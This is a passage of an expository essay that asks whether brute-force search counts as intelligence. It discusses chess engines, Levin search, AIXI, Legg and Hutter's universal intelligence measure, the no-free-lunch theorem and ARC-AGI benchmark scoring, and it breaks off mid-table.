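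Suppose that one design in a million is good enough, and two systems each find one. System A needs a million tries and System B needs ten. Both have a power of 20 bits, but A gets 0.00002 bits per try and B gets 2, so B is 100,000 times as efficient. A blind search would also need a million tries on average, so A's result is no evidence that it had any information about the problem. A blind search would succeed within ten tries only about once in 100,000 runs, so B almost certainly had some information about where to look.

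Division gives sensible results here because both systems solved the same problem, but it can rank systems badly when they solved different problems. Guessing the result of a coin toss takes two tries on average and yields one bit, or 0.5 bits per try. A system that finds the one-in-a-million design in 100 tries gets 0.2 bits per try, so division ranks it below the coin guesser. It works better to subtract log2(N) bits for N tries, because N blind tries are worth about that much and anything beyond it must have come from guidance (or luck). System A then scores 20 − 20 = 0 bits, and System B scores 19.9 − 3.3 = 16.6 bits. The coin guesser scores 0, and the system that took 100 tries scores 13.3. Blind search scores zero on problems of every size, as Newell and Simon's definition requires.

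### Counting failures

Even System B might have been lucky, and a fair test would repeat the task many times. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, treat the number of failures before the first success as a random variable, X. The smaller its expectation and variance, the more intelligent the system is at that task. They first called their test the Survival Game, by analogy with a species whose members try to answer a deadly question one at a time, and renamed it the Intelligence Test in a later version. It has three levels:

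| Level | Expected failures | Variance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Infinite | Infinite | Comparable to blind enumeration |
| Capable | Finite | Infinite | Able to solve the task, but unpredictable |
| Autonomous | Finite | Finite | Reliable without supervision |

The level depends on how quickly long runs of failures become rare. Suppose the probability of x failures falls as 1/x^α. The expected number of failures is then a sum of terms x · 1/x^α, or 1/x^(α − 1), which is finite only if α > 2. The variance also depends on x², which gives terms of 1/x^(α − 2), so it is finite only if α > 3. The boundaries between the levels are therefore at α = 2 and α = 3.

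In practice, the researchers ranked all possible answers by the scores a model gave them and treated this ranking as the model's order of attempts, instead of making it try again after each failure. An image classifier that ranks the right animal fourth has therefore failed three times. For longer texts, they gave a language model the beginning of a passage written by a person and counted how many words it ranked above the passage's actual next word.

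On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images was close to Autonomous. On harder tasks, almost everything was Limited, including image models, search engines, recommendation systems and language models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The larger language models were close to Capable at writing code and at competition mathematics, but did much worse at primary-school sums. Zhan and colleagues extrapolated the trend with model size and calculated that a language model would need 10^26 parameters to be Autonomous at general tasks, and that the chips to hold it would cost 40 million times the market value of Apple.

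These results cover systems from 2024 and earlier. For the primary-school sums, the test measured how highly a model ranked the correct number immediately after the question, with no room for working. The 10^26 figure also depends on the assumption that models improve only by getting larger. The paper mentions DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that improved at mathematics and coding by trying solutions and learning from the successful ones. The projection is weak evidence about models of that kind.

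A deeper problem with the levels is that no real search space is infinite. Zhan and colleagues therefore count a number of failures as infinite if it is close to what blind enumeration would produce, much as people treat the Sun as infinitely far away when they assume its rays are parallel. Without this rule, a blind guesser would be Autonomous, because if each guess succeeds with probability p, the expected number of failures is (1 − p)/p and the variance is (1 − p)/p², both finite. For the bicycle lock, the expectation is 9,999 failures, which a thief could get through in an afternoon, so it is unclear why that should count as infinite. The digit classifiers can fail at most nine times because there are only ten digits, yet one of them gets an "infinite" expectation. The levels therefore describe the shape of a curve more than the resources needed to use a system.

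The count can also overstate failure in writing, because a sentence usually has many good continuations and the test accepts only one of them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference answer gives only an upper limit on the number of failures.

### Chess

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the players have the same goal and programs can count the positions they examine. In 1949 Shannon distinguished Type A programs, which examine every line of play to a fixed depth, from Type B programs, which examine only the lines that look important. He expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. But according to the Chess Programming Wiki's entry on *brute force*, Type B programs lost their lead in the early 1970s to programs that searched almost everything, and most programs today are closer to Type A, with some selectivity.

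These programs became practical through alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35^8, or about 2 trillion, lines. In the best case, when the program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 3 million without changing the decision. So even in "brute-force" chess, the savings come from what Newell and Simon called intelligence. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later became the chief designer of IBM's Deep Blue, titled a 1993 forum post "alpha-beta pruning != brute force".

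In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In a 2018 paper, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, and Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

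| Player | Positions per second | Positions in a three-minute move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Up to 200 million | Up to 36 billion |
| Stockfish (2018 match) | 60 million | 11 billion |
| AlphaZero (2018 match) | 60,000 | 11 million |
| Human master | Less than 1 | Perhaps 100 at most |
| Network without search (2024) | Not applicable | About 35 ratings, one per legal move |

By this count, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish with a thousandth of the search, and a human master is far more efficient than either. However, AlphaZero uses much more computation per position because it runs each one through a large neural network. It also isn't obvious what these numbers measure. A player has only about 35 moves to propose, so a blind proposer with a perfect checker would need at most about 35 tries. Deep Blue searched billions of positions mainly to find out which of those moves was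 good. A measure of efficiency that counted only proposals would leave out almost all of that search.

### Whether Deep Blue was intelligent

People who had expected a chess champion to need general intelligence had to decide whether Deep Blue had it or chess didn't require it. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he had once thought chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov later compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. McDermott, who also defended the lookup table, disagreed, writing in a 1997 newspaper article that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

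In the discussion below *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues against dismissing Deep Blue by giving its programmers the credit. The programmers made a fixed effort once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button, whereas Deep Blue had to find good moves afresh in every game. He therefore compares Kasparov with Deep Blue itself and considers Deep Blue the more powerful optimiser. This claim about power leaves open which of the two was more intelligent.

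By the efficiency criterion, the answer lies between Hofstadter's and McDermott's. Deep Blue was somewhat intelligent at chess, but much less so than Kasparov, whom it beat. It pruned its search, and its chips evaluated positions using some 8,000 features that its designers had worked out with grandmasters' help. But Kasparov played at about the same level while examining hundreds of millions of times fewer positions. His comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock is poor, because an alarm clock does not choose among alternatives, but he had a point that the machine made up for weaker judgement by searching more.

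### The cost of preparation

The search-free network is a harder case. Measured only by positions examined per move, it is at least as efficient as a grandmaster. But it searches so little because it was trained on the results of Stockfish's searches. Its training set contained about 15 billion ratings of moves, each of which took Stockfish a twentieth of a second to produce, for a total of some 24 years of computing time.

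If a measure of efficiency counted only the work done while a system runs, Block's lookup tree would score near the top, since each reply takes a single lookup. The Weasel program would also score very well, saving about 121 bits over blind typing, even though its checker contained the answer from the start. A defensible measure has to include preparation somehow. As an alternative to dividing by resources, Yudkowsky's post suggests measuring how much earlier optimisation went into making a system that good.

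Human brains are the product of 3.85 billion years of evolution. If a measure of efficiency counts all of that history among the resources people use, then people are no more efficient than evolution, and neither is anything they build, including AlphaZero. Yudkowsky wants a measure that ranks human engineers far above evolution, so it has to leave out at least some of this history.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) use homing pigeons to distinguish the intelligence of a species from that of an individual. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but nobody calls an individual pigeon intelligent for it, because evolution gave the ability to the whole species. One can similarly distinguish a trained network, which plays chess with little computation, from the training process, which used a great deal of computation to find out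 how to play. The network inherits the result of training much as the pigeon inherits the result of evolution. The AI researcher François Chollet builds this idea into his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and the practice it gets.

Another option is to spread the computation used in training over all the games a system later plays. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself and ran 800 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, its training took 3.5 trillion simulations. At the rates in the table, Stockfish examines about 650 billion positions as one side in a 60-move game. With training included, AlphaZero would have been less efficient than Stockfish if it had played only one game, but it is more efficient after six. Over the whole match, it examined about 150 times fewer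 positions than Stockfish, even counting its training. (This ignores the many test games that Stockfish's developers ran to improve it.) So the efficiency ranking can depend on how often a system uses what it has learned, which is reasonable for a measure of computation but odd for a property like intelligence.

### Faster hardware

A computer a thousand times as fast as Deep Blue could examine the same 36 billion positions in less than a fifth of a second. It would be a thousand times as efficient in its use of time, even though its search method would be the same. It would be no more intelligent if efficiency were measured by the number of tries, because it would make just as many as Deep Blue.

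Some psychologists treat speed as part of intelligence. Pothos and Widdows describe accounts that identify intelligence with the speed of information processing, which experimenters sometimes measure with tasks as simple as judging whether two lines are the same length. But they note that machines already surpass people in nearly every such respect, and find that these accounts explain little of what is special about human intelligence. Speed is useful for comparing brains that work in roughly the same way, but it is much less informative when one system reaches a decision after examining a hundred positions and another needs to examine billions.

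There is also a case against counting resources at all. Suppose a supercomputer reasons as well as a ten-year-old, while a phone with a thousandth of its computing power reasons as well as a nine-year-old. The phone is far more efficient, but most people would say the supercomputer is more intelligent. The efficiency criterion seems to describe good design but leave out part of what "intelligence" normally means.

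The best reply is to compare systems at equal resources and drop the single score. The economist Robin Hanson pushed Yudkowsky towards this view by arguing that dividing output by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output depends on its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that his division was "very naive". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both score the same per operation. But the second is probably much better designed, because doubling the number of tries gives a blind search only one extra bit, and the second mind got 40 more.

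He accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. Suppose again that half of all bicycle lock owners use a date as their code. One thief tries the 366 dates and then gives up, while another tries all 10,000 codes in random order. After 366 tries, the first has opened half the locks and the second about 4%. After 10,000 tries, the second has opened them all and the first is still at half, so neither ranks above the other. A third thief, who tries the dates first and then the other codes, does at least as well as both at every point and ranks above them.

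This ordering treats hardware sensibly because it compares systems on equal hardware. It also gives the supercomputer credit for its results, since nobody knows how well the phone's program would do with a thousand times the power. DeepMind ran a comparison of this sort in chess, and AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

### Where intelligence begins

Under Newell and Simon's definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, with blind search as the natural zero. The definition sets no threshold above which a system counts as intelligent. The thief who listens for clicks is well above zero, but this is a modest achievement. Zhan and colleagues try to set thresholds with their levels, but these depend on how large a number must be to count as infinite.

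The lack of a threshold isn't a serious objection by itself, since people can tell who is taller without a threshold for "tall". A more serious problem is that some of the stupidest programs get extremely high scores. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in reply to Yudkowsky that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it. Another critic raised the task of printing 10 million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it on the first try. Composing a pleasant song of the same length would score fewer bits, because there are many pleasant songs.

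Yudkowsky replied that the digit task looks easy only to someone who already knows the rule. For a searcher who doesn't know it and learns only whether each attempt passed or failed, the task would be harder than the song. The short program gets its score from the insight of the person who wrote it, so a fair assessment should also consider how hard the program was to find. Legg still objected that simple algorithms on modest hardware could reach enormous scores, and that nobody would call them powerful minds.

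Legg's objection is convincing against a score from a single task, because a programmer can always supply the trick in advance. Yudkowsky includes "cross-domain" in his definition to prevent this. A program that prints identical digits can do nothing else, and Deep Blue couldn't have played draughts without new programming. If a system finds good answers early in many unrelated tasks, including some its makers never considered, its success is much harder to attribute to a programmer's insight.

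## Generality and the search through all programs

The generality criterion rightly rules out programs that can do only one thing, such as Deep Blue or the printer of identical digits. Levin search, a procedure that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, is a harder case. It tries every possible program and checks each one's output, so it can solve any problem that some program can solve, provided a checker can recognise the answer. Yet it fits into a few lines of code and contains no knowledge of mathematics, chess or anything else. Anyone who equates intelligence with the range of problems a system can solve has to explain why Levin search isn't the most intelligent program ever written.

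### How Levin search works

Suppose someone has two programs for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. Running both at once, each at half speed, gives the answer in at most twice the time the faster one needs. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, presents Levin search as extending this idea from two programs to all programs. The search needs a fast checker because, as Marcus Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, an arbitrary program can output anything.

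There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have equal shares of the running time. In Levin's scheme, a program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l. These shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Without the condition, the one-bit strings 0 and 1 would use up all the time and leave none for longer programs.

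An ordinary computer has to run the programs one after another. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run each program of up to log2(t) bits, shortest first, for at most t × 2^−l steps.
3. If an output passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise, double t and return to step 2.

The limits matter because some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance. With the limits, a program that never stops uses up only the time allotted to it.

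Suppose a 3-bit program solves the problem in 5 steps, including the check. In the rounds with budgets of 8, 16 and 32, it gets 1, 2 and 4 steps, too few to finish. In the next round, with a budget of 64, it gets 8 steps and succeeds. By then the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, about 25 times as many as the program needs by itself.

The same reasoning gives the general slowdown. Let t* be the number of steps the successful program needs, including the check. If all programs ran in parallel, this one would receive a fraction 2^−l of the steps, so the search would take 2^l × t* steps. In the version with rounds, a search that stops at budget T has used at most 2 + 4 + ... + T steps, which is less than 2T. Chedid assumes that the successful program uses its whole final allowance, so t* = T × 2^−l and the total is less than 2^(l+1) × t*. The program may need only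 a little more than half of that allowance, as in the example, which can double this bound. The slowdown is roughly 2^l in both versions.

### The cost of trying every program

A 200-bit program takes up 25 bytes, the same as 25 characters of plain text. For such a program, the slowdown is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If the program solves a problem in a millionth of a second, Levin search could take 5 × 10^46 years to solve it.

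Mathematicians still find the method interesting because, as *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes, this factor may be huge but is the same for problems of every size. Suppose the 200-bit program finds an n-bit answer in n² steps. Levin search then takes about 2^200 × n² steps, while trying every possible answer takes up to 2^n. Searching through all programs is therefore faster for answers longer than about 216 bits. At 1,000 bits it is more than 10^234 times faster, although neither search would finish in practice.

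The search is almost blind. It is biased toward short programs, but it tries the same programs in the same order whatever the problem is, and it doesn't use failures to choose what to try next. It therefore challenges step 2 of the three-step argument, because if unlimited range were enough for intelligence, a process that does little more than propose blindly and check would be intelligent after all.

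Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, proposed a remedy in 1985 that Chedid thinks deserves more attention. People don't start from scratch with every new problem, and a machine could likewise store its earlier solutions and build new programs out of references to them. Naming one of 1,000 stored routines takes about 10 bits. If five of them could replace the 200-bit program, the replacement would need only about 50 bits and the slowdown would fall from 10^60 to 10^15, but the search would then be guided by earlier solutions.

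Hutter found another way to avoid the factor of 2^l. His algorithm searches for proofs that one program does the same job as another within a certain time, and it mostly runs the program with the best proven time limit. It is only about five times slower than the best such program, plus a fixed but enormous delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. He also points out that some problems don't suit Levin search, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, because he knew of no way to check the result faster than by doing the multiplication again. Neither method can handle problems without a precise specification.

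### Legg and Hutter's measure

Levin search looks for the answer to one problem at a time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure how well an agent copes with every kind of situation, including those in which it has to act and learn from the consequences. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

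Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
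| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

One of their environments gives a reward of 2^−k in round k if the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates between two actions gets all the available reward, one that picks between them at random gets half on average, and one that always repeats the same action gets none.

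The weight 2^−K(μ), like the shares in Levin search, halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 30-bit environment about a billionth, so perfect success in the 30-bit environment adds about as much to the score as a millionth of the full reward in the 10-bit one. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 instead. The weights depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure length, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher.

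The ranking matches common sense in simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Deep Blue ranks below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

### AIXI and the cost of thinking

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment in E that could have produced its experiences so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It works through every possible future in each of them and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It scores highest because it maximises the same weighted average that the measure calculates. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that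 Hutter had designed around AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of something requires knowing what every shorter program would output, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever stop. The measure can still rank AIXI because it treats an agent only as a rule for choosing actions based on experience, whether or not anything could carry out the rule. Hutter also designed a computable version that does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per action. It needs about t × 2^l steps for each action, so its running time grows exponentially with program length, as it does in Levin search.

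AIXI is an extreme form of brute force, so the objection is that a measure that ignores how much computation an agent uses will rank brute force highest. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately. They argue that a resource limit in a definition of intelligence is either superfluous, because reality imposes one anyway, or wrong. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. Likewise, they "simply do not care" how Block's lookup table works if it really succeeds in a wide range of environments.

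The rat example, like that of the phone and the supercomputer, is an objection only to dividing performance by resources. The claim that a limit would be superfluous is weaker. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. An agent that takes 10^50 years over each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second, even though the slow agent could never run that long in reality.

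The measure does penalise some trial and error, but only when the agent acts on its wrong guesses. An agent that looks for a factor of 8,633 by submitting one guess per round may lose reward with each wrong guess. An agent that tries the divisions privately and submits only the correct factor loses no reward, however many it tries. Legg and Hutter describe the measure as a test of how quickly an agent learns from data. They consider computational efficiency an important goal for AI research, but not part of intelligence.

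### Smith's definition

The mathematician Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, argued that an intelligent system must not need absurd amounts of time or memory. He considered a machine that prints random bits while a supervisor discards everything except the intelligent statements. This is a generate-and-check search with a very capable checker, and Smith objected that it would take far too long.

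He defines a test as two programs. A problem generator produces an endless series of problems, each with secret information, and a solution checker uses the problem and the secret to score the answers. The system being tested isn't told the generator's rule and has to work out what to do from its scores. It may submit as many trial answers as it likes, but only the last one for each problem counts. One system is more intelligent than another on a test if its total score is higher after a long enough time. A slow system gets through fewer problems, which lowers its score.

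Both programs must be fast, which Smith takes to mean that their running time grows no faster than some power of the length of their input. His definition therefore uses the class of problems called NP, whose answers a computer can check quickly even if finding them is hard. He accepts that this excludes composing a good tune, because only people can judge the result, and he argues that a test that needs human judges would be unfair to non-humans. Legg and Hutter object that a practical restriction like this has no place in a definition. They misdescribe it as a restriction to problems that computers can solve quickly, but their objection also applies to the wider class that Smith chose.

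Even with the requirement of efficiency, a search through all programs again ranks highest. Smith proves that one system can eventually do about as well as any fast competitor on every such test. The system goes through all fast programs, calculates how each would have scored on the problems so far, and answers with the best one it has found. It spends half its time running this program and half looking for a better one. The delay before it catches up with a competitor is exponential in the length of the competitor's program, but no fixed delay, even one of 10^60 steps, affects the result under a definition based only on long-run performance.

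Smith doubts that anyone can avoid this delay in the worst case. Modern ciphers scramble a message with a secret key, and finding an N-bit key amounts to finding a program with an N-bit description. Most experts believe that no method can break a good cipher much faster than trying all 2^N keys. A search that could reliably find the right program much faster could also break the cipher.

Smith has more success reducing the computation each try takes. In the sequence of binary words 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, only one digit changes at a time. If a search goes through programs in a similar order, it can keep most of the previous program's intermediate results and recalculate only the part that changed. Smith proves that the average computation per program then stays constant however long the programs are, although the number of programs still grows exponentially with length. The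 proof covers only programs without loops, and he calls his attempt to extend it to loops a failure.

Smith's example is the formula for solving quadratic equations. He estimates that about 10^17 formulas have the same number of symbols, so a computer that tested a billion a second would need about three years to try them all. Finding the formulas for cubic and quartic equations this way would take far too long. A cleverer program could take many sets of values for A, B, C and x, use standard algebra to find that Ax² + Bx + C is always zero, and pass this equation to existing software that can solve it. His other suggestions are also forms of guided search, such as making small changes to a program and keeping the ones that help. His definition gives brute force the highest rating in the long run, but most of his advice on building an intelligent machine is about avoiding it.

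### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to show that guidance gains nothing overall. David Wolpert and William Macready, who named it, proved in 1997 that every search method that never tries the same candidate twice does equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

Suppose there are three boxes in a row, A, B and C, and each is either empty or contains a coin. A searcher may open two boxes and always starts with A. The "stay close" method opens B next if A contains a coin, and C if it doesn't. The "fixed order" method always opens B next. The "move away" method opens C if A contains a coin, and B if it doesn't. The table shows how many coins each method finds, with 1 for a coin and 0 for an empty box.

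| Boxes A, B, C | Stay close | Fixed order | Move away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

The totals are equal because the first box gives no information about the others. Whatever A contains, half of the remaining arrangements have a coin in B and half have one in C.

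In a forum debate about whether general intelligence is possible, one participant defined intelligence as the power to optimise, and general intelligence as having this power on all problems. The participant concluded from the theorem that random search and its variants are the only general intelligences. On this definition, human minds are specialised, since they do well on only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

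The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it implies that all methods perform equally well on average, which gives random search no advantage. Random search does reach every candidate eventually, but so does a method that tries its best guesses first and then everything else, like the thief who starts with dates. Nor does the theorem support the participant's claim that no intelligent method beats random search on *most* problems. It is about averages, and a method can do slightly better than random search on many problems and much worse on a few.

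Another participant replied, more importantly, that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible problems. A random draw almost never has any pattern. With 1,000 boxes there are 2^1,000 arrangements, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. A machine that could outperform people in this universe would be impressive even if it were helpless in a universe of pure noise, where everything else would be helpless too. Legg and Hutter make this point formally, noting that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight instead of treating all environments equally.

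Suppose that coins in the three boxes come in clusters, so that the contents change at most once along the row. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Over the other six arrangements, "stay close" finds 7 coins, "fixed order" 6 and "move away" 5. Over the two excluded arrangements, the ranking reverses, and "stay close" finds 1 coin, "fixed order" 2 and "move away" 3. A guided search therefore has to make assumptions that fit the world it works in. Anyone who claims that a system is general has to specify which problems count and how much time the system has to solve them.

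## Brute force on the ARC intelligence tests

François Chollet attempted such a specification in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which he published with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded in 2024, now calls this set ARC-AGI-1 and has added two harder tests. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could solve from memory. Within a year, programs that mostly tried combinations of grid operations were solving a good number of them, and the later versions are partly meant to prevent this.

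### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet argues that skill at a task says little by itself, because a programmer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill relies on four terms:

- The **scope** is the range of tasks under consideration. Chollet thinks a test of general AI should use the range that humans can handle.
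- **Priors** are what the system knows before it meets a task.
- **Experience** is the information it receives while learning the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those in which the system learned.

He measures the last three by program length, as shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Without his weights and averages, the score for reaching a given level of skill at one task is

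generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 2. The other has priors of 0.8 and needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5.

Chollet's formula doesn't count how many rules a program tries, though he mentioned computing time and energy as possible additions. If a program sees three examples and internally tests a billion rules on them, only the three examples count against it. A brute-force program can therefore score lower because of its built-in knowledge, but not because of how much it searches.

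A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is a manifestation of intelligence.

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area fully enclosed by green is yellow. The solver gets a new first grid and must produce the second, with every cell correct. The puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and require only basic notions such as objects and enclosure.

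The ARC format suits generate-and-check search. A proposer can produce candidate rules, and a checker can run each rule on the example pairs. The checker is fast but not perfectly reliable. For example, "fill every enclosed area" and "fill every enclosed area of fewer than 20 cells" may both fit all the examples but give different answers on the new grid.

### The 2020 competition

In 2020 the competition site Kaggle offered $20,000 in prizes for programs that could solve ARC puzzles, and 913 teams entered. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private test puzzles by brute-force search over a library of handmade operations. Johan Sokrates Wind, who wrote the winning program, had written 142 functions that transform grids, and the program tried them in sequences of up to four. There are about 2.9 million sequences of three functions and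 407 million of four. The search itself used little insight, but Wind had chosen the functions with puzzles like these in mind, so the program had what Chollet calls strong priors.

Similar programs dominated ARC for the next three years. The foundation's technical report on its 2024 competition found that, across all the 2020 entries, 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, always with some form of brute-force program search. The figure shows how much of the test such methods could solve collectively, though no single program could have scored 49% without knowing which entry to trust on each puzzle. The designers concluded that a large share of the puzzles gave little information about general intelligence, and they treated this as a flaw in the test rather than as evidence that the programs were halfway to intelligence.

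### The o3 preview and cost per task

In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It reported results for two compute settings:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens (pieces of text) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High efficiency | 6 | 33 million | 75.7% |
| Low efficiency | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |

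The low-efficiency run used 172 times as much computation as the high-efficiency run and roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The foundation initially estimated that the high-efficiency run cost about $20 per puzzle, while it could pay a person about $5 to solve one. Chollet still considered the result a breakthrough, because no amount of extra computation would have brought an older model such as GPT-4 to these scores. But both scores came from the same model, and it would be odd to say that it was more intelligent in the low-efficiency run.

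ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. For its test sets, the foundation dropped the puzzles that the 2020 entries had solved and added ones that require several rules, rules applied in sequence, or working out what symbols mean. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The extra steps slow brute force much more than they slow people. Wind's 142 functions can form 2.9 million three-step sequences, which a computer testing a million a second could check in three seconds. They can form 8 trillion six-step sequences, which would take the same computer three months. Wind's program scored 1.6% on the new test.

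The foundation also began reporting the cost per task beside every score. It conceded that brute force would solve ARC-AGI given unlimited time and resources, but denied that this would be intelligence. The concession and the denial are the first two steps of the three-step argument, and reporting the cost responds to the third. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost, on the grounds that true intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Cost is a rough measure of efficiency, since a price cut makes a system look more efficient without changing how it searches.

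It also leaves out any searching that a developer does beforehand. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process for millions of puzzles. The tries then take place during training, and the model may need hardly any during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence that anyone had trained it in the way described.

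By the end of 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was nearly solved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% in that year's competition and that the top score was 91.25%, up from about 24% a year earlier.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

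The games were also tested against blind search. Random play could win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, the same odds as guessing the combination of a four-digit bicycle lock on the first try. Opening levels could be easier because they serve as tutorials, and random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. In the report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation had hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. If a typical successful first-time player needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, its score for that level is

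S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

This is the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. Squaring makes waste expensive. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Here is a made-up game of five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
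|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
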